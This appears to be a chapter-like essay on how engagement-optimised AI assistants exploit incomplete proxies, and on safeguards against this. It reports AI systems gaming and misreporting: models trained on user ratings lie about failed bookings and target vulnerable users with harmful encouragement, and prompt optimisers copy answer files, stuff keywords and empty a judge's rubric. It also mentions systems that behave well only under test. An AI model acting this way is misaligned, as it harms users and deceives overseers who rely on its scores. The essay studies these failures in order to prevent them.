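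The fourth invariant is a floor on well-being. If the layer could measure the user's utility and require at least 1 per session, the ranking would have to choose the science videos, because only they would qualify. None of the other three rules forces that choice. If the floor were zero, the ranking would choose the quizzes, much as optimisation in the attribute model left each protected quantity exactly at its floor.

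But the layer records time, and a longer session could come from a higher *q*, which is good for the user, or a higher *p*, which is bad for her. Kleinberg and colleagues show that behaviour within sessions isn't enough to tell which. A rule about content can't distinguish them either, because a design feature such as autoplay can raise *p* for the same videos. The floor therefore needs a separate measurement of how the user is doing.

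### What users say they want

In *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) looked for the gap between behaviour and preference on Twitter. They preregistered their hypotheses and analysis, and ran the audit in February 2023. For each of 806 users, they used a browser extension to collect the first ten tweets that the engagement-based algorithm would have shown, and they also collected the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users then rated both sets in mixed order, without being told which tweets came from which set.

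The algorithm's tweets expressed more anger than those in the chronological set, by 0.47 standard deviations (SD), and more hostility towards the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 SD. When asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these, users rated the algorithm's political tweets 0.18 SD lower than the chronological ones, but rated its tweets overall 0.06 SD higher. They also reported feeling both happier and angrier when reading the algorithm's choices. The ranking therefore served users slightly better on average but worse on political tweets, a difference that an overall engagement figure would not show.

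Ranking by stated preference has drawbacks too. When Milli and colleagues re-sorted the same tweets by what each user had asked for, anger and partisanship fell. Most of the reduction came from removing tweets by the user's political opponents. Hostility towards those opponents stayed about the same.

In a smaller study, *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), participants aged 18 to 24 spent one minute with a mock feed of eight posts. They then divided ten coins among eight comparable posts according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to reliable sources than to unreliable ones, but hadn't engaged more with reliable sources in the mock feed.

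In interviews, 20 of the participants arranged up to 15 posts into an ideal feed for an invented person, such as a young activist. Random selections from the same posts resembled an engagement-ranked feed more closely than these ideal feeds did.

This is weak evidence of how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues deliberately left out four people who didn't show one. The participants were also choosing for someone else, and the comparison feed ranked posts by their total engagement on Facebook, with no personalisation. The study is more useful for showing how people explain the gap. One participant had liked a conspiracy post and then received many unwanted posts like it.

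### Why a floor on well-being is hard to enforce

Both studies measured what people want to see, which is closer to well-being than a click is, but not the same. Companies have also tried to measure well-being itself. In *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking*, Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues (2024) summarise the public evidence and a workshop with 18 participants from industry and academia. They report that changes to ranking typically move broad outcomes such as well-being by less than 0.05 SD over one to six months. In 2018 Facebook surveyed 100,000 people about a large change to its feed and found no difference in general well-being between people who had received the change and a group that had gone without it for six months. When Instagram hid the number of likes, reports of negative social comparison fell by 2%, but well-being didn't measurably change.

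Ranking may still affect well-being. Cunningham and colleagues warn that an average change of 1% may be a 10% change for a tenth of users, and the experiments also miss effects that work through what other people post. But the experiments do show how little information would be available for enforcing a floor on well-being. An experiment needs about 6,300 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.05 SD at the usual 5% significance level.

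A layer that protects one user has a sample of one. Suppose her weekly score averages 5 out of 10 and varies with an SD of 1 point because of work, weather and colds. A rule that stops the notifications when her score falls below 4 would fire in about 16% of weeks, or eight weeks a year, even if the assistant has no effect on her. If the assistant lowers her average by 0.1 points, which is 0.05 SD if the SD across users is 2 points, the rule would fire in about 18% of weeks, or nine or ten a year. The same rule would almost never fire for a user whose average falls from 9 to 7 because of the assistant.

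This kind of floor can still be worth having because it gives people a rest from notifications when they are doing badly, whatever the cause. But it doesn't detect whether the assistant is the cause, which requires comparing groups over weeks or months.

Narrower outcomes are easier to protect. One platform told the workshop that it can reduce unwanted contact from strangers for teenagers but finds it quite difficult to raise their general well-being. A rule that blocks strangers' messages to teenagers acts directly on that contact, and the layer can check it one message at a time.

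### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The sycophantic version of ChatGPT shows how a product can get worse for its users while the measurements look good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on users' ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they tipped the model towards pleasing the user. The thumbs-up reward was therefore probably one cause among several.

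OpenAI says that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. It did so even though the company's written specification for its behaviour explicitly discouraged sycophancy.

Nobody had turned that sentence into a test that could stop a release. OpenAI's blocking safety evaluations looked mostly for harm by malicious users. It had no deployment evaluation for sycophancy, although some of its researchers were studying emotional reliance. The results of its tests on the model's behaviour generally looked good, and OpenAI gave those and the A/B tests more weight than the doubts of some expert testers.

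The release finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, OpenAI had decided from early usage and feedback that the behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. User feedback had probably contributed to the problem it helped OpenAI notice. OpenAI said in an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT develop over time.

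Caps, quiet hours and consent checks would have allowed almost all of these replies, because an exact program can't tell a flattering reply from an honest one. A ban on specific advice, such as telling a user to resign on the spot, might have stopped some of the worst replies if someone had thought to write it.

A general rule against sycophancy is harder to apply. Suppose a user says that her business plan is sound, and the model agrees. If the plan is sound, the reply is correct, but it is still sycophantic if the model would have agreed just as warmly with a user who called the same plan hopeless. The layer observes only one of these conversations, so it can't check this directly. A judge could estimate sycophancy from the text, though imperfectly, but only if someone had already decided to check for it.

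A rule on releasing new versions of the model would have had a better chance. A release is also an effectful action, and releases are rare enough to test extensively. OpenAI could have given each candidate pairs of prompts in which users took opposite sides, and blocked any version that agreed with both sides more often than the last one did. After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it was adding sycophancy evaluations to its deployment process, and committed to blocking launches over behavioural problems even when A/B tests look good.

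### Training on users' approval

OpenAI changed several things at once, so the case doesn't show what a reward for approval does on its own. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this directly in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its makers had trained to be safe. In each round, the model talked to simulated users, other language models rated the conversations as those users might, and training made highly rated replies more likely.

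Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In therapy-like conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs or commit violence. When a ticket-booking tool failed, the model learned to tell customers that the booking had succeeded, because they couldn't see the error and gave bad ratings when told about it.

In a more realistic version of the therapy conversations, only 2% of the users rewarded such encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from descriptions of their character and encouraged their harmful plans, while giving everyone else appropriate advice. It scored no worse than the original model on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, because the harm was confined to a few people.

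Averages over real users would have the same weakness. If an assistant lowers the well-being of 2% of its users by half an SD and leaves the others unaffected, the average falls by 0.01 SD. An experiment would need about 157,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that drop.

Williams and colleagues also tried a filter, the closest their experiment comes to an enforcement layer. A second model, GPT-4o-mini, removed conversations it judged harmful from the training data. This often reduced the harm. In the booking task, though, the trained model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk customers out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in such weather. In the therapy conversations and a set of political questions, the filter removed much of the problematic material, but the trained model still learned harmful behaviour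 from the borderline cases that remained.

The booking task is a good test for invariants. "Tell a customer that a booking has succeeded only if the booking system has confirmed it" is a useful precondition, and a layer that recognised such claims could enforce it by checking them against the log. The remark about the weather breaks no rule because it makes no claim about the booking, but the customer is left without a ticket or an explanation.

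Adding ordinary safety examples was less effective. Even at up to 75% of the training data, they did little to reduce the harm, though they improved the model's scores on the safety tests. When Williams and colleagues let a trained model reason in writing before replying, it almost always justified the harmful advice by appealing to the user's well-being. A judge that gave weight to such explanations would be relying on text that cites the product's stated intent to justify advice that contradicts it.

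The users in these experiments were programs, and Williams and colleagues concede that some of the simulated feedback was unrealistic, so the results don't measure how many real people would reward a chatbot for bad advice. They show that a model can find such people if they exist, even with a simple training method. The same harm emerged in Gemma-2 models of up to 27 billion parameters. These models are small and old by current standards, and Williams and colleagues expect better optimisation to make manipulation more effective.

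### When engagement and value go together

There are also good reasons to think that engagement often tracks value. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value, ranking by time is nearly as good for users as ranking by utility. Let *p* be at most α and let every *v* lie within β of some level *v*₀, with *W* = 1. The loss is then at most

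2β*T* + α(*v*₀ + β)/(1 − α),

where *T* is the time spent on the content that is best for the user. With α = β = 0.05, *v*₀ = 2 and *T* = 5, she loses at most about 0.6 of a utility of about 5. An app that offers only language lessons of similar quality might meet these conditions. An assistant that can show anything probably doesn't.

Evidence from the platforms also suggests that companies need not choose between value and growth. According to Cunningham and colleagues, participants generally believed that many measures of quality, such as scores that penalise clickbait, keep more people coming back. Facebook removed some of these measures from the ranking for a random group of users. After a month, the group was more active by most metrics and viewed about 0.4% more items, but after two years it was less active. When YouTube demoted videos that it classified as trashy, watch time was down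 0.5% after three weeks, but within three months it had recovered and risen above that of a comparison group.

Companies typically run the experiments that decide a launch for only one or two weeks. In both cases, an experiment that short would probably have favoured the worse option if judged on engagement alone. Part of the apparent conflict between engagement and value may therefore come from experiments that are too short. There is less evidence that what people say they want to see correlates with retention. Several platforms told the workshop that at least one of their models for predicting survey answers did, but Cunningham and colleagues know of no clear public evidence for this.

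Replacing an engagement ranking with a chronological feed doesn't reliably help either. In a 2020 experiment, switching people to chronological feeds raised the share of untrustworthy content they saw by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram. The normal ranking also included quality measures, which may explain the difference.

Content creators respond to the ranking too. *Clickbait vs. Quality* (Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier, 2024) models creators who can attract engagement through quality or tricks such as clickbait. Once creators adapt, a platform that ranks by quality can get more engagement than one that ranks by engagement. Ranking by engagement can even leave users worse off than random recommendations.

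In the same model, a rule that makes tricks harder for creators can lower the average quality of what people consume. This is probably because users skip content that isn't worth their time, so creators who annoy them with tricks have to compensate with quality. When creators use fewer tricks, they need less quality to keep users from skipping.

Retention is a better guide than session length because returning to an app is a more deliberate choice than watching one more video. In the three-content example, people would come back for science videos if their time is worth up to about 1.9 per item, compared with about 1.02 for quizzes and 0.54 for gossip. If alternatives vary widely between users, a company can therefore learn that science videos are the most valuable by counting how many users return.

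It learns this from the people who have something better to do. Suppose a lonely user has few alternatives, so her *W* is 0.5. Gossip is worth 0.5 to her, and science videos would be worth about 7.4. She returns for the gossip freely and with full foresight, and stays for 14 items. She has consented, she stops before ten at night, and her weekly score may be slightly higher than before she installed the app.

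## What leaves the optimiser less to exploit?

The lonely user's assistant can follow every rule and still fill her evenings with gossip, because its training rewards the time she spends with it and no rule changes that reward. Its makers can keep adding rules, but they can also reduce the incentive to exploit gaps in them. They can do this by improving the proxy, optimising it less, or checking the results in ways that training can't influence.

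### Holding the missing attributes steady

In the attribute model, maximising an incomplete proxy depletes the attributes it leaves out. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this stops if the system can't change those attributes. The designer fixes them at their starting levels and uses the true utility, with those levels filled in, as the proxy. The proxy then equals the true utility in every state the system can reach, so raising the proxy always raises the true utility.

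In the earlier example, the user has twelve units of time, and her well-being is the sum of the square roots of her engagement, sleep and friendships. Suppose she starts with seven units of engagement, one of sleep and four of friendships, which gives a well-being of 5.65. The proxy covers only engagement and sleep. If the layer holds friendships at four, the optimiser can only move units between engagement and sleep. It does best with four of each, which raises her well-being to 6. If nothing protects friendships, the optimiser moves those four units too and ends with six of engagement and six of sleep, which lowers her well-being to 4.90.

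This would keep everything the designer forgot from falling below today's level. But nobody can design a layer to protect a specific quantity that nobody has named, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge that the set of such quantities is probably large and unknown. Researchers working on impact minimisation try to avoid listing them by limiting how much a system changes the world as a whole. One version penalises a system for making the world differ from how it would have been without the system. But a well-being assistant is supposed to make a difference, and a penalty large enough to stop it crowding out friendships might also stop it helping someone sleep.

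### Revising the proxy

Designers can also change the proxy while the system runs. In another version of the model, a person checks the state of the world at regular intervals and gives the system a new proxy, keeps the old one, or switches the system off.

That isn't enough by itself. A system could destroy a huge amount of a missing attribute for a tiny gain in a listed one before anyone reacts. Switching such a system off at once gives the best guaranteed result. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient system, which reduces a missing attribute only to free resources for increasing the proxy.

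With an efficient system, the designer should list the attributes with the highest sensitivity. The sensitivity of an attribute is

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ),

the utility gained per unit of resource spent on it. Near the current state, whatever the system takes from a less sensitive attribute is worth less than what it adds to a more sensitive one. The user therefore gains, provided that the person revises the proxy before the system has moved too far.

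Suppose the user has six units of engagement, four of sleep and two of friendships, for a total value of 5.86, and the proxy can include only one attribute. An extra unit is worth most where she has least, so the designer picks friendships. If the optimiser moves one unit from sleep to friendships, the total rises to 5.91. An extra unit of sleep is then worth as much as an extra unit of friendships, and the guarantee no longer holds. If the optimiser kept the same proxy and moved another half unit from sleep to friendships, the total would fall to 5.90. If nobody revised the proxy, all twelve units would end up in friendships, for a total of 3.46.

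Combining the two repairs removes this limit. At each step the designer lists the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system holds everything else steady. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that this leads to the best feasible state if the utility function is concave and the cost function convex, which roughly means diminishing returns and rising costs. In the example, one exchange between engagement and sleep brings the user to 5.97, and another between sleep and friendships brings her to 5.99.

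All this requires the designer to know how much each attribute matters to the user at each moment, which is most of why well-being was hard to specify. The system must also change the world slowly compared with the time people take to respond, and leave them free to change its proxy. For example, a friendship may take months to fade, but an assistant's makers can replace its notification model overnight.

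Marklund and colleagues also see promise in continually revising the reward, because their catastrophe theorem assumes that the designer fixes it in advance. They suggest that an agent could ask about outcomes it is unsure of, but leave it to future work to establish when this would prevent a catastrophe. The agent could also learn to influence the answers, just as a model trained on simulated users' approval learned to manipulate the users who rewarded it.

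### Learning what the patches have in common

Suppose a cleaning robot breaks a white vase and its designers forbid it to break white vases. It then breaks a blue one, and they forbid that too. The designers could treat these rules as examples and train the robot to infer what they were trying to prevent, instead of adding a rule for every colour.

The makers of the well-being assistant could train a model on messages they have blocked. From "Anna might be upset with you" and "Anna has been quiet lately", the model might learn to reject anything that makes people anxious about their friends. It would be acting as a judge, so it would make the errors such judges usually make.

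A preference for simple explanations helps in the vase case, because "don't break vases" is simpler than a list of colours. It could also lead the system to the wrong lesson, "don't do what the reviewers notice", which is simple too and fits every patch, since each patch followed something a reviewer had noticed. A system that learned this would get better at hiding its mistakes.

Patching loopholes one at a time has worked poorly against a capable search. In the early 1980s, Douglas Lenat's program Eurisko designed fleets for a naval wargame. The rules required some ships to stay back as fuel tenders. Eurisko used warships as tenders, then swapped them with damaged ships at the front. The organisers slowed this exchange from 1982. According to Lenat, the rule changes created more loopholes than they closed. One new trick was to have a damaged ship sink itself so it wouldn't slow the fleet.

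### Optimising less

If a proxy is good only up to a point, designers might stop pushing at that point. Marklund and colleagues prove a result of this kind, which they call Goldilocks' Law. It starts from *P*₀, an even spread over the policies that look best to someone who knows nothing about the environment or the designer's wishes. The agent then picks the distribution over policies, *P*, that maximises

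λ · (expected proxy reward under *P*) − *D*(*P* ‖ *P*₀),

where *D* measures how far *P* has moved from *P*₀ and λ is the optimisation pressure. With λ near zero the agent hardly departs from *P*₀, and with a very large λ it does whatever scores highest on the proxy. The theorem concerns any limit on how much information the proxy carries about the true reward, however tight. Within that limit, some proxy and some positive λ let the agent do better than the contemporary value. The only condition is a chance that some of the starting policies are truly better than others.

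An invented example shows how optimisation pressure can help up to a point and then hurt. The well-being assistant has 1,000 possible messaging strategies, all equally likely at first. Of these, 500 are dull and score 0 on both engagement and benefit, 499 are useful and score 1 on both, and one is manipulative and scores 2 on engagement and −5 on benefit. The formula multiplies each strategy's starting probability by e raised to the power λ times its engagement score, then rescales the probabilities to add up to one.

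| Pressure (λ) | Chance of the manipulative strategy | Average engagement | Average benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 1.3% | 0.89 | 0.80 |
| 4 | 9.7% | 1.08 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 44.6% | 1.45 | −1.68 |

Developers already limit pressure by keeping a language model close to its pretrained version or by stopping training early, as Marklund and colleagues mention. The theorem doesn't specify where to stop. The assistant's makers observe only the engagement column, where the values increase with every row, so they can't find the stopping point there either. The theorem also lets the designer choose the proxy, so it doesn't guarantee that engagement will work at any pressure. Marklund and colleagues accept that less pressure also means less benefit from a capable system.

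A quantilizer, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, limits optimisation pressure by sampling from a base distribution of actions that seems reasonably safe, such as messages that human staff might write. It ranks the actions by the proxy and picks at random from the top fraction *q*. No action can become more than 1/*q* times as likely as it was in the base distribution, so the expected harm is at most 1/*q* times what it would be under that distribution.

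Suppose staff are equally likely to write any of 1,000 messages. Two of them are harmful and have the highest predicted open rate, 30%. The rest are harmless, with predicted rates spread evenly between 0 and 20%. A maximiser always sends a harmful message. A quantilizer with *q* = 0.1 picks at random from the top 100 and sends a harmful one 2% of the time, compared with 0.2% for the staff. Its average predicted open rate is about 19%, nearly double the staff's 10%.

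Small risks add up, as they do with shields that accept some risk. Over 90 notifications in a month, the quantilizer has an 84% chance of sending at least one harmful message, compared with about 16% for the staff. The protection also depends on the base. If a tenth of the staff's messages were manipulative and those got the most opens, every message from the quantilizer could be manipulative. Invariants are a useful complement, because a rule that blocked one of the two harmful messages would roughly halve the risk per message.

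Designers can also cap the reward from the proxy during training. Moskovitz and colleagues proposed this in 2023 for language models trained on several reward scores at once. Past a certain level, a higher score no longer meant better output, so their method reduces the weight on a score as it reaches that level. For the assistant, time in the app might earn reward up to twenty minutes a day and nothing beyond. But to find the right level, designers need a separate measure of quality that they trust, and the level can shift when the other scores change. Laidlaw and colleagues argued in 2024 for limiting how far the situations a trained model brings about can differ from those a trusted model brings about, because small changes in individual actions can add up to a very different outcome.

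### Checks that the learner can't persuade

The same problems arise when a system improves an agent by rewriting its prompt. One language model proposes changes, the agent runs with the new prompt, and another language model judges the results. Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, describes months of running such loops on contract review, legal compliance and code quality. Scores sometimes rose for the wrong reasons:

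- In a contract test with 47 cases, agents found saved result files, copied the expected answers and scored 100%. In a sealed environment without tools, the same set-up scored 68.1%.
- A judge of written explanations favoured certain keywords. The optimiser had the agent pack them into every explanation, and the pass rate rose from 23.1% to 80.0%. The agent had become no better at finding defects.
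- A data error had marked contracts without required tax clauses as compliant. The optimiser deleted the tax rules from the agent's prompt, because following them made the agent disagree with the labels.
- The optimiser replaced a code judge's entire rubric with a placeholder. The scoring program couldn't read the judge's output and silently entered 3 out of 5 for everything. This happened to be closer to the reference scores than the judge's real ratings, so the loop chose the empty rubric as the winner.

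Wahi tried to improve the code judge by rewriting its rubric. After four rounds, its exact agreement with the reference scores had fallen from 46.3% to 42.6%. Requiring the judge to write its reasons before giving a score, without changing the rubric, raised agreement to 51.9%. The reference scores came partly from another model, since experts had rated only 15 of the 54 code directories.

In the system Wahi now uses, when fixed programs reject a change, the judge can't overrule them. Each proposed change first goes through mechanical checks that limit the number of edits and examples, search for instructions to read files or run commands, and test that the prompt's output format is unchanged. A language model then reviews the wording. If it approves, the system applies the change, reruns the tests and undoes the change if the pass rate falls. The models that propose and review changes have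 no tools, so they can neither apply a change nor look for the answers. Wahi also plants a few "canary" cases that no honest agent could pass, so that a perfect score triggers an audit.

Over about fifty rounds of optimisation, Wahi counts 13 rejections or reversals. In six of them, the reviewing model had approved a change that then lowered the pass rate, once from 88.9% to 33.3%. Three others involved instructions to read files or run commands. The count deserves some caution because it includes the empty rubric, which Wahi writes elsewhere was caught only by a human audit. Two more rejections arose because the optimiser's instructions allowed more examples than the checks did. Most of the test suites had fewer than 20 cases, and all the models came from one family.

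The mechanical checks can't assess meaning. Suppose the optimiser adds a rule that contracts may not run longer than twelve months. It might have taken the limit from a published standard, or from three failed cases that happened to exceed it. The rule would read the same either way, but it is likely to work on new contracts only if it came from the standard. Wahi leaves this decision to the reviewing model and describes the model's approvals as informed opinions. Mechanical checks also can't detect whether a judge has treated a typing error as more serious than an illegal three-year term.

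Rerunning the tests still relies partly on a judge, because a language model decides which cases pass in two of the contract suites. A change that merely produces outputs the judge favours can therefore raise the pass rate and be kept. So can a change whose outputs match wrong labels. The assistant's makers would face this problem if they accepted a new version because a judge rated its messages as caring.

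### Checking predicted consequences

A limit on notifications applies whatever their effects. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, propose checking the effects directly. A guaranteed safe system, in their sense, has three parts:

- The world model describes mathematically how the system affects its surroundings, including what remains uncertain.
- The safety specification describes which effects are acceptable.
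- The verifier produces a proof, or a bound on the probability of a violation, that the system meets the specification according to the world model.

The shields described earlier fit this pattern, with the abstraction as the world model. Dalrymple and colleagues have much broader systems in mind. They use "safety" to mean any important requirement of correct behaviour, so a specification need not be a safety property in the technical sense.

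Dalrymple and colleagues argue that testing alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system. OpenAI and others tested ChatGPT for months before its release, yet users got around its precautions within a day. Attackers may be better than testers at finding dangerous inputs, and a deceptive system might recognise tests and behave well only during them. The paper compares AI today with early bridge-building. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade, and a better theory of structures later brought the failure rate below 0.4% per decade.

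This approach would work very well against evasion by rewording. If both messages about Anna make a lonely user equally anxious, an accurate world model predicts the same effect for both, so the verifier treats them alike. The optimiser could still exploit effects that the world model gets wrong and harms that the specification omits.

Specifications remain difficult to write because, as Dalrymple and colleagues concede, neither "harm" nor "cause" is easy to define formally in general, although people can sometimes define harm for a particular setting. They suggest using several specifications, or a learned distribution over them, so that the guarantee doesn't depend on a single definition. This helps when the specifications fail in different ways. If every specification for the assistant leaves out friendships, the verifier will approve a plan that destroys them.

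The world model has to cover every future effect that matters to the specification, and should preferably overestimate danger where it is unsure. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns against judging such a model by predictive accuracy alone. A small error in the model's observations, memory or predictions can lead to an unsafe decision, and later updates can preserve the error. Optimisation makes this worse, because a model that predicts 99% of evenings correctly might still be wrong about the unusual evenings that an engagement-maximising assistant would try to bring about.

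*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) sets out a more optimistic plan, in which agents learn a predictive model and a simpler symbolic version of it together. Verification then works on the symbolic version. The plan draws on research showing that agents can learn world models with measurable error and use them to improve their behaviour with guarantees. Engineers can allow for an error they can measure, as a cautious shield allows for uncertain inflow into a water tank. But they can measure it only against something they can observe, such as the reading on the tank's gauge. For a user's well-being, they have at best a weekly questionnaire.

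### Trusting the most cautious plausible theory

If nobody knows which world model is right, a verifier can consult several. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares this to a committee of wise people who each have a theory that fits the evidence, and one of whom is right. If the committee acts only when even its most pessimistic member considers the risk acceptable, the true risk must be acceptable too.

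Real theories aren't equally plausible, so Bengio and colleagues give each one a posterior probability, meaning its probability given the data so far. Each theory also yields an estimate of the harm an action would cause. The verifier multiplies the two for each theory, finds the theory with the largest product and uses that theory's harm estimate as its bound.

Suppose the assistant proposes a long conversation at 21:55, and its makers have three theories about how likely this is to harm the user.

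| Theory | Posterior probability | Chance of harm | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Late conversations rarely matter | 90% | 1% | 0.009 |
| They often cost her sleep | 8% | 30% | 0.024 |
| They nearly always do | 2% | 90% | 0.018 |

The average risk across the theories is 5.1%. The second theory has the largest product, so the verifier uses that theory's risk estimate, 30%, as its cautious bound. With a limit of 10%, the verifier would stop the conversation using this bound but allow it using the average.

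The bound holds once the true theory is the most probable. The chosen theory's probability is then no higher than the true theory's, but its product is at least as large, so its estimate of harm must be at least as high. In the example, the bound would be far too low if the third theory were true, because the data haven't yet raised that theory's probability enough. For independent observations, Bengio and colleagues prove that the true theory eventually becomes the most probable, provided that it is on the list and has a starting probability above zero. Nobody can tell from the general result when this has happened. They also derive bounds for data in which one observation affects the next. Those bounds are needed for an assistant because its users change in response to what it does.

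This method leaves an optimiser less to exploit than a single world model would, because the optimiser can't exploit an error in one theory if another plausible theory predicts harm. The method is also more cautious, as is a shield whose abstraction allows for too many possibilities. As long as the data are insufficient to determine how an app affects people, the verifier may block almost everything.

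Bengio and colleagues require a source of data about harm rather than a safety rule written by the developer, and they leave the construction of that source to future work. They also note that if some unusual states cause harm to go unrecorded, an agent could defeat the bound by seeking out those states. An assistant that fills in "Well" when it asks how the user slept would be doing this.

### Stopping when measures disagree

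An optimised plan that exploits a flaw in its goal often looks wrong in other respects. *Detect Goodhart and shut down*, an online essay, proposes checking for this with an equivalent of validation data, which machine-learning researchers hold back from training to test whether a model generalises. The designer describes the desired outcome in many overlapping ways, gives the optimiser some of the descriptions, and keeps the rest for checking. If the plan fails the hidden checks, the system shuts down and the designer reworks the goal.

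In the essay's example, the goal is hot coffee on the user's desk in five minutes. The hidden checks include no loud noises in the house, normal use of energy and water, and the same number of people in the building. A commenter on the essay describes a real case from the game Minecraft. Claude Sonnet was asked to collect wood and took it from someone's house. A hidden check that other people's buildings stayed intact would have caught this.

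A planner that knows about the checks can try to get around them. The essay proposes giving the agent a conditional goal, which is to pursue the task if its description is correct and shut down otherwise. This should give the agent a reason to seek an accurate test of the description, much as a patient wants an accurate medical test. One critic replied that the patient wants the truth because it serves her health. An agent that prefers completing the task to shutting down might still try to influence the result. The essay suggests making the agent prefer shutdown, so that if it could rig the test, it would rig it towards shutting down. Nobody has yet shown how to build this preference into a trained model.

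Another critic pointed out that a clever solution and an exploited loophole can look alike. If a hidden check requires coffee to be made with the kitchen kettle, the system would shut down even if it got a good cup from somewhere else. The checks should therefore describe things the user wants for their own sake, such as a quiet house.

Wahi uses a simple version of this test, in which the system raises a warning when the pass rate improves on the cases the optimiser can use but not on the hidden cases it can't. On a suite of 100 cases, the two rates rose together, by 11.1 and 10.5 percentage points, which suggests a real improvement. Most other suites had only four to eight hidden cases, too few to detect much besides a collapse.

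The assistant's makers could optimise return visits and keep users' sleep and contact with friends as hidden checks. If visits rose while sleep fell, they would halt the rollout. Because they wouldn't train on the sleep data, the assistant couldn't learn to influence the sleep reports directly. But the checks would need thousands of users to detect a small change, and if the makers kept adjusting the assistant until it passed, they would be optimising the hidden checks as well.

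### One check or several

*A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (Bensalem, Dong and colleagues, 2026) argues that no single layer can certify that an agent is safe, because the relevant facts become available at different times. In the paper's example, a caregiver asks a robot to visit rooms 12, 15 and 18 before three o'clock, bring water to anyone who needs it, and not disturb people who are resting. One layer checks the plan against the request and the rules before the robot has observed anything. A second compares the plan with current conditions and cancels the visit to room 15 because staff are carrying out a clinical procedure there. While the robot moves, a third limits the force of its arm and stops the robot if a resident steps into the corridor.

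An engineer could put all this in one program that runs at three different moments, but Bensalem and colleagues reply that this would rebuild the three stages inside a single component. Their claim is about when checks must happen. It is convincing for robots, but the third stage has less to check in software agents that never move anything.

The chance that the whole system is safe is the product of each layer's probability of doing its job, given that the earlier layers have done theirs. If engineers know only the three layers' overall success rates, they can add them and subtract 2 to get a minimum for that chance. If each rate is 99%, the system is safe at least 97% of the time, even if the layers' failures are connected.

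Bensalem and colleagues also give a tighter bound, which adds the probability that each pair of layers fails together. This formula overstates safety when all three layers can fail at once. Suppose a fault in a shared language model disables all three layers 1% of the time and they never fail otherwise. The system is then safe 99% of the time, but the formula gives 97% plus three times 1%, or 100%. The simpler bound, 97%, is still correct.

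Faults shared between layers matter most when an optimiser is searching for them. If three layers are built in different ways, the optimiser must find an action that passes all three, but layers that rely on the same language model may share a single weakness. Bensalem and colleagues recommend using separate models, though they note that leading models are trained on much of the same data.

The gossip video recommended to the lonely user would pass all three layers, because she asked for recommendations, it is nine in the evening, and the video plays correctly. The harm to her friendships appears over the following months, after the checks have finished.
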